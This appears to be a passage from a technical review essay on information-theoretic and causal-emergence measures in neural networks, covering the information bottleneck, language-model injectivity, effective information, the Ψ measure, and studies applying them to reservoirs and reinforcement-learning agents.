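Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for tanh networks with almost any weights. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment, the true information about the input was therefore 12 bits at every stage of training. The reported rise and fall was a change in the estimate, and the measured curve flattened towards 12 bits when Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller. For inputs that vary continuously, the true value is infinite.

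Language models are also one-to-one, or injective, in this sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Sutter and colleagues had proved a similar property for random weights, and the new proof extends to trained ones. It has three steps:

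1. For any two prompts, the distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. Some setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights have probability zero of landing where it vanishes.
3. A finite number of training steps can stretch and bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

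Nikolaou and colleagues then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activations. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the activations match. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, though it needed the activations at every position, not just the last.

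The proof assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, enough to distinguish all prompts of up to about 3,860 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Some longer prompts must therefore share a vector on a real computer, although nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance. The result also applies only to activations that some text can produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that steps such as normalisation map many vectors to one, so a model is not invertible for arbitrary vectors.

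### What compression can still mean

A layer can keep every input distinct and still place some of them so close together that the difference hardly matters. To measure this, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which made the layer's information about its input finite. That information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise. For example, four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits when all four are distinguishable. If three of them merge into one cluster, 0.81 bits remain. They found that the information fell when inputs of the same class clustered together, and that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring the same clustering.

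Measuring information this way still requires choosing a noise level. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different amounts of information once noise is added, so an arbitrary noise level makes comparisons between networks meaningless. It is better to choose a level at which the network still works. Goldfeld and colleagues' image classifiers made about 50 errors on handwritten digits without noise, 51 with noise of size 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. A network of this kind can evidently work without details much finer than 0.1, although a network trained without noise might still use them.

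Compression can also mean discarding only what is irrelevant to the task. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks inputs with a relevant and an irrelevant part, information about the irrelevant part fell even where total information about the input rose. This happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate later phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found compression in ReLU networks on tasks with irrelevant information, and a 2023 study that found both fitting and compression phases in a large image classifier. However, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that results can support or contradict the bottleneck theory depending on the binning method.

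Research on language models has revived the two-phase account. *Learning is Forgetting* compares models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters and reports that the two larger ones first gained information about their outputs and then lost information about their inputs. The smallest completed the first phase but didn't approach the theoretical optimum. Prompts remain distinguishable in the exact activations, so the information must be lost only at some limited resolution. As with epiplexity, the amount of information depends on what an observer can extract, and the observer that matters for a layer is the rest of the network.

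This kind of information loss is a coarse-graining if later layers respond to the clustered inputs in the same way. But it isn't evidence that the network has learned a rule, because a network that had memorised random labels could cluster the inputs with each label just as tightly.

### Effective information

Theories of causal emergence concern whether a coarse description of a system predicts or determines its future better than a detailed one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed the first widely used measure, effective information, in 2013. To calculate it, a researcher sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and finds the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. If grouping the states raises this number, the system shows causal emergence.

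For example, suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, and D always leads back to D. If we intervene to set the system to each state equally often, the four next states are equally common, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state still leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it is A, B or C and none if it is D. That averages 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If A, B and C count as one state, each of the two resulting states determines the next state, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

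Hoel (2025) explains in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that a coarse description can gain in this way by averaging out noise, as in the example, or by merging different causes that have the same effect. Neither is possible with the exact activations of a one-to-one network, because each activation vector that a prompt produces in one layer leads to a single vector in the next, and no other prompt leads to that vector. Effective information is therefore already at its maximum on this set of states, and any grouping lowers it. To apply the measure to such a network, researchers must first add noise or bins, which brings back the problem of choosing a resolution.

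Even after choosing a resolution, researchers can't try every grouping of states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. McKenzie therefore lists the need to choose a coarse-graining strategy beforehand as a limitation of the theory.

### The whole minus its parts

Rosas and colleagues proposed a measure that is easier to calculate because it needs only recordings of a system and one coarse variable V chosen by the researcher. They compare how well V predicts its own future with how well the system's individual units X¹ to Xⁿ predict it:

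Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱ now; V next).

Suppose two units, each 0 or 1, change at random, except that their sum always stays odd or always stays even. V records whether the sum is odd. V's present value completely determines its future value, which gives 1 bit of information, while neither unit alone gives any information about V's future, so Ψ is 1. A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence under this definition.

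A negative Ψ is hard to interpret because the sum counts shared information repeatedly. Suppose three units all hold the same random bit and V is that bit. V carries 1 bit about its own future, but each unit also carries 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. With 500 such units it would be −499. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back information that the units share. In the three-unit example, the first correction adds the common bit back twice and brings Ψ to 0. Information shared by smaller groups of units requires further corrections, and the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the system. With only the first few corrections, Ψ can therefore be far below zero in a large network even if the network has an emergent variable.

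### A reservoir with a bottleneck

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) applied Ψ to a network during training. The network's main part is a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random weights. A trained linear layer reduces the 500 activations to ten numbers, and a final linear step predicts the next input from only those ten. The inputs are randomly rotated, ten-dimensional recordings of three-dimensional chaotic motion. Rajpal and Goodman used the three strongest principal components of the ten numbers as V.

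Without the bottleneck, the network learned its training data but failed on new rotations and on kinds of motion it had not seen. However, the coarse-graining from 500 numbers to ten is part of the design. The final step receives only those ten numbers, so they screen off the 500 units from the prediction however well the network is trained. Training determines only which ten combinations of units the network uses.

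During training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ first fell and then rose. Trained networks whose V predicted its own future better made smaller errors on average. Among networks whose V predicted its future equally well, errors were smaller when individual units predicted V less well. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that networks generalise better when their coarse variable is both predictable and spread over many units. They found a similar fall and rise in Ψ in brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

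The researchers also compared Ψ with an information-bottleneck loss, which rose and then fell, and changed direction somewhat later than Ψ did. This comparison has the same problem as the original bottleneck experiments. V is an exact linear function of the 500 units, so the true information between V and the units is infinite, and any finite value depends on rounding or on some adjustment to the calculation. Ψ avoids this problem because V doesn't determine its own future exactly. But the researchers' formula for mutual information captures only linear relationships, so if a single unit predicts V non-linearly, the formula misses that information and Ψ comes out too high.

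In November 2026, Rajpal and Goodman compared this change in Ψ with their measure of how independent the learned encoding is of the reservoir's settings, using 100 combinations of settings. The independence measure completed half of its total change by about the 8th pass through the data. Ψ reached its lowest point by about the 10th pass and completed half of its later rise by about the 40th.

They repeated the training with targets scrambled in time, and with targets from a different recording. In both controls, Ψ fell as before but did not recover, and independence from the settings rose early and then levelled off. By the end of training, networks with the true targets had gained about 115 nats more in Ψ than the controls (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

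These controls matter because a measure that changes whenever a network trains can't distinguish a learned rule from mere fitting. The early phase isn't evidence of structure, since it appears even when the target has no temporal order to learn. The later rise is better evidence because it occurs only when the input can predict the target, but it could still reflect memorisation. The trained layer has only about 5,000 weights, so it has little capacity to memorise a long shuffled sequence, and the control networks probably never fitted their targets. The controls therefore don't include a network that fits its training data closely without learning how the motion works.

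Rajpal and Goodman interpret the fall in Ψ as a memorisation phase and the rise as grokking. Their November results don't fit that interpretation well, because errors on new rotations and on unseen kinds of motion fell steadily from the start, along with the training error. There was therefore no period when the network had learned only its training set.

The first term of Ψ would be only about 13 nats even if each of V's three components had a correlation of 0.9999 with its next value. Most of the 115-nat gain must therefore come from the terms for individual units and the correction for information that pairs of units share. In this experiment, a rise in Ψ mainly means that single units became worse predictors of V, which is consistent with a more distributed encoding. That is a weaker finding than a coarse variable becoming much better at predicting itself. Ψ was also negative throughout,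 as Rajpal and Goodman expected with 500 units, so only its changes are informative.

### Predicting reward from early training

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to earn reward. The six simulated environments ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Two training methods, two architectures and ten random starting points gave 40 runs per environment. Pigozzi and Levin calculated a measure related to Ψ from a layer of 64 activations.

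Causal emergence, measured over the first 20% of training, predicted the final reward better than each of five standard measures did alone, including entropy and the size of the activations, in all six environments. The five measures combined predicted better than causal emergence in four environments, about equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combination improved predictions in three environments and made no clear difference in the others. So causal emergence may contain some additional information, but it seems mostly to summarise what the simpler measures already capture.

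Pigozzi and Levin also checked whether causal emergence changed over training in the direction associated with higher reward. It did in five environments, with scores from 0.35 to 1.00 on a scale from −1 to 1, but in Crafter the score was −0.95. The standard measures did about as well on this test.

The researchers' simplified calculation also limits what they can detect. The full measure is impractical for 64 units, so they split the units into two groups, averaged each group and analysed the two averages. This misses any structure that averaging cancels out. They also didn't intervene on the activations, and they say their results can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

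### Does the answer depend on the chosen coarse-graining?

In each of these studies, the researchers chose both the coarse variable and the measure. Rajpal and Goodman could have used all ten bottleneck numbers for V instead of three components, and Pigozzi and Levin could have divided the 64 units differently. If other reasonable choices gave a different result, the result would depend as much on the choice as on the network.

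Hoel's newer theory, published in *Patterns* in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*, is meant to remove some of this freedom. Effective information multiplies a measure of causal strength by the logarithm of the number of states, so it favours detailed descriptions. In Hoel's example, a system has eight states in two groups of four and jumps at random within its current group. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The newer theory leaves out the factor for size and uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines how reliably causes produce their effects with how specific each effect is to its cause. The eight states score 0.33 and the two groups score 1.

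The newer theory also considers a sequence of increasingly coarse descriptions and measures the improvement each one adds, instead of selecting only the best one. According to Hoel, it can detect emergence without assuming that every state is equally likely, an assumption in the original theory that critics had disputed. But someone still has to choose the sequence, and searching all possible sequences remains impractical for large systems.

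Hoel also objects to measures such as Ψ because they use mutual information from observed data. For example, if a unit always keeps its current value and is 1 in half of the recordings, its present state carries 1 bit of information about its future state. If it is 1 in 99% of recordings, its present state carries only 0.08 bits, although the mechanism is the same. This is a serious problem for comparisons between tasks or between animals. It matters less for the reservoir, because its weights are fixed and its inputs come from the same sources, so its units behave the same way throughout training.

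Hoel and Krakauer and colleagues also disagree about what counts as emergence. Hoel argues that a coarse description can be closed, meaning that its present state determines its next one, and still add nothing. For example, if each of eight states always leads back to itself, any grouping of them is closed but none improves on the original. Krakauer and colleagues would ask whether the coarse description is shorter and still predicts, which doesn't require it to have more causal power than the detailed one. Their question is easier to apply to a deterministic network, since the exact activations already determine everything that follows.

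*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* uses category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps, to define emergence relative to a chosen coarse-graining and a chosen property. The coarse-graining must be of an allowed kind, do more than relabel the system, and improve the property. In one example, two networks of 450 nodes are each reduced to nine communities. Three measures of connectivity all improve for one network and all worsen for the other, so reducing detail does not by itself produce emergence.

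Under this definition, a judgment is objective once the researcher has fixed the coarse-graining and the property. Searching for the best coarse-graining leaves the researcher less freedom to choose, but several may tie, and the best may not improve on the original description. Critics of the original theory of causal emergence objected that such a search could select a grouping that has high effective information but misrepresents the detailed dynamics. Later versions require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

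This makes the assumptions clear but leaves the choice of property to researchers. To find out whether a network uses a coarse variable, they would need to test the variable's effect on the output, which causal abstraction does and Ψ doesn't. In the reservoir, researchers could swap the three components of V between two recordings, leave the rest of the bottleneck unchanged, and check whether the predicted motion changes accordingly. Doing this before and after the rise in Ψ would show whether the rise marks a change in what the network uses.
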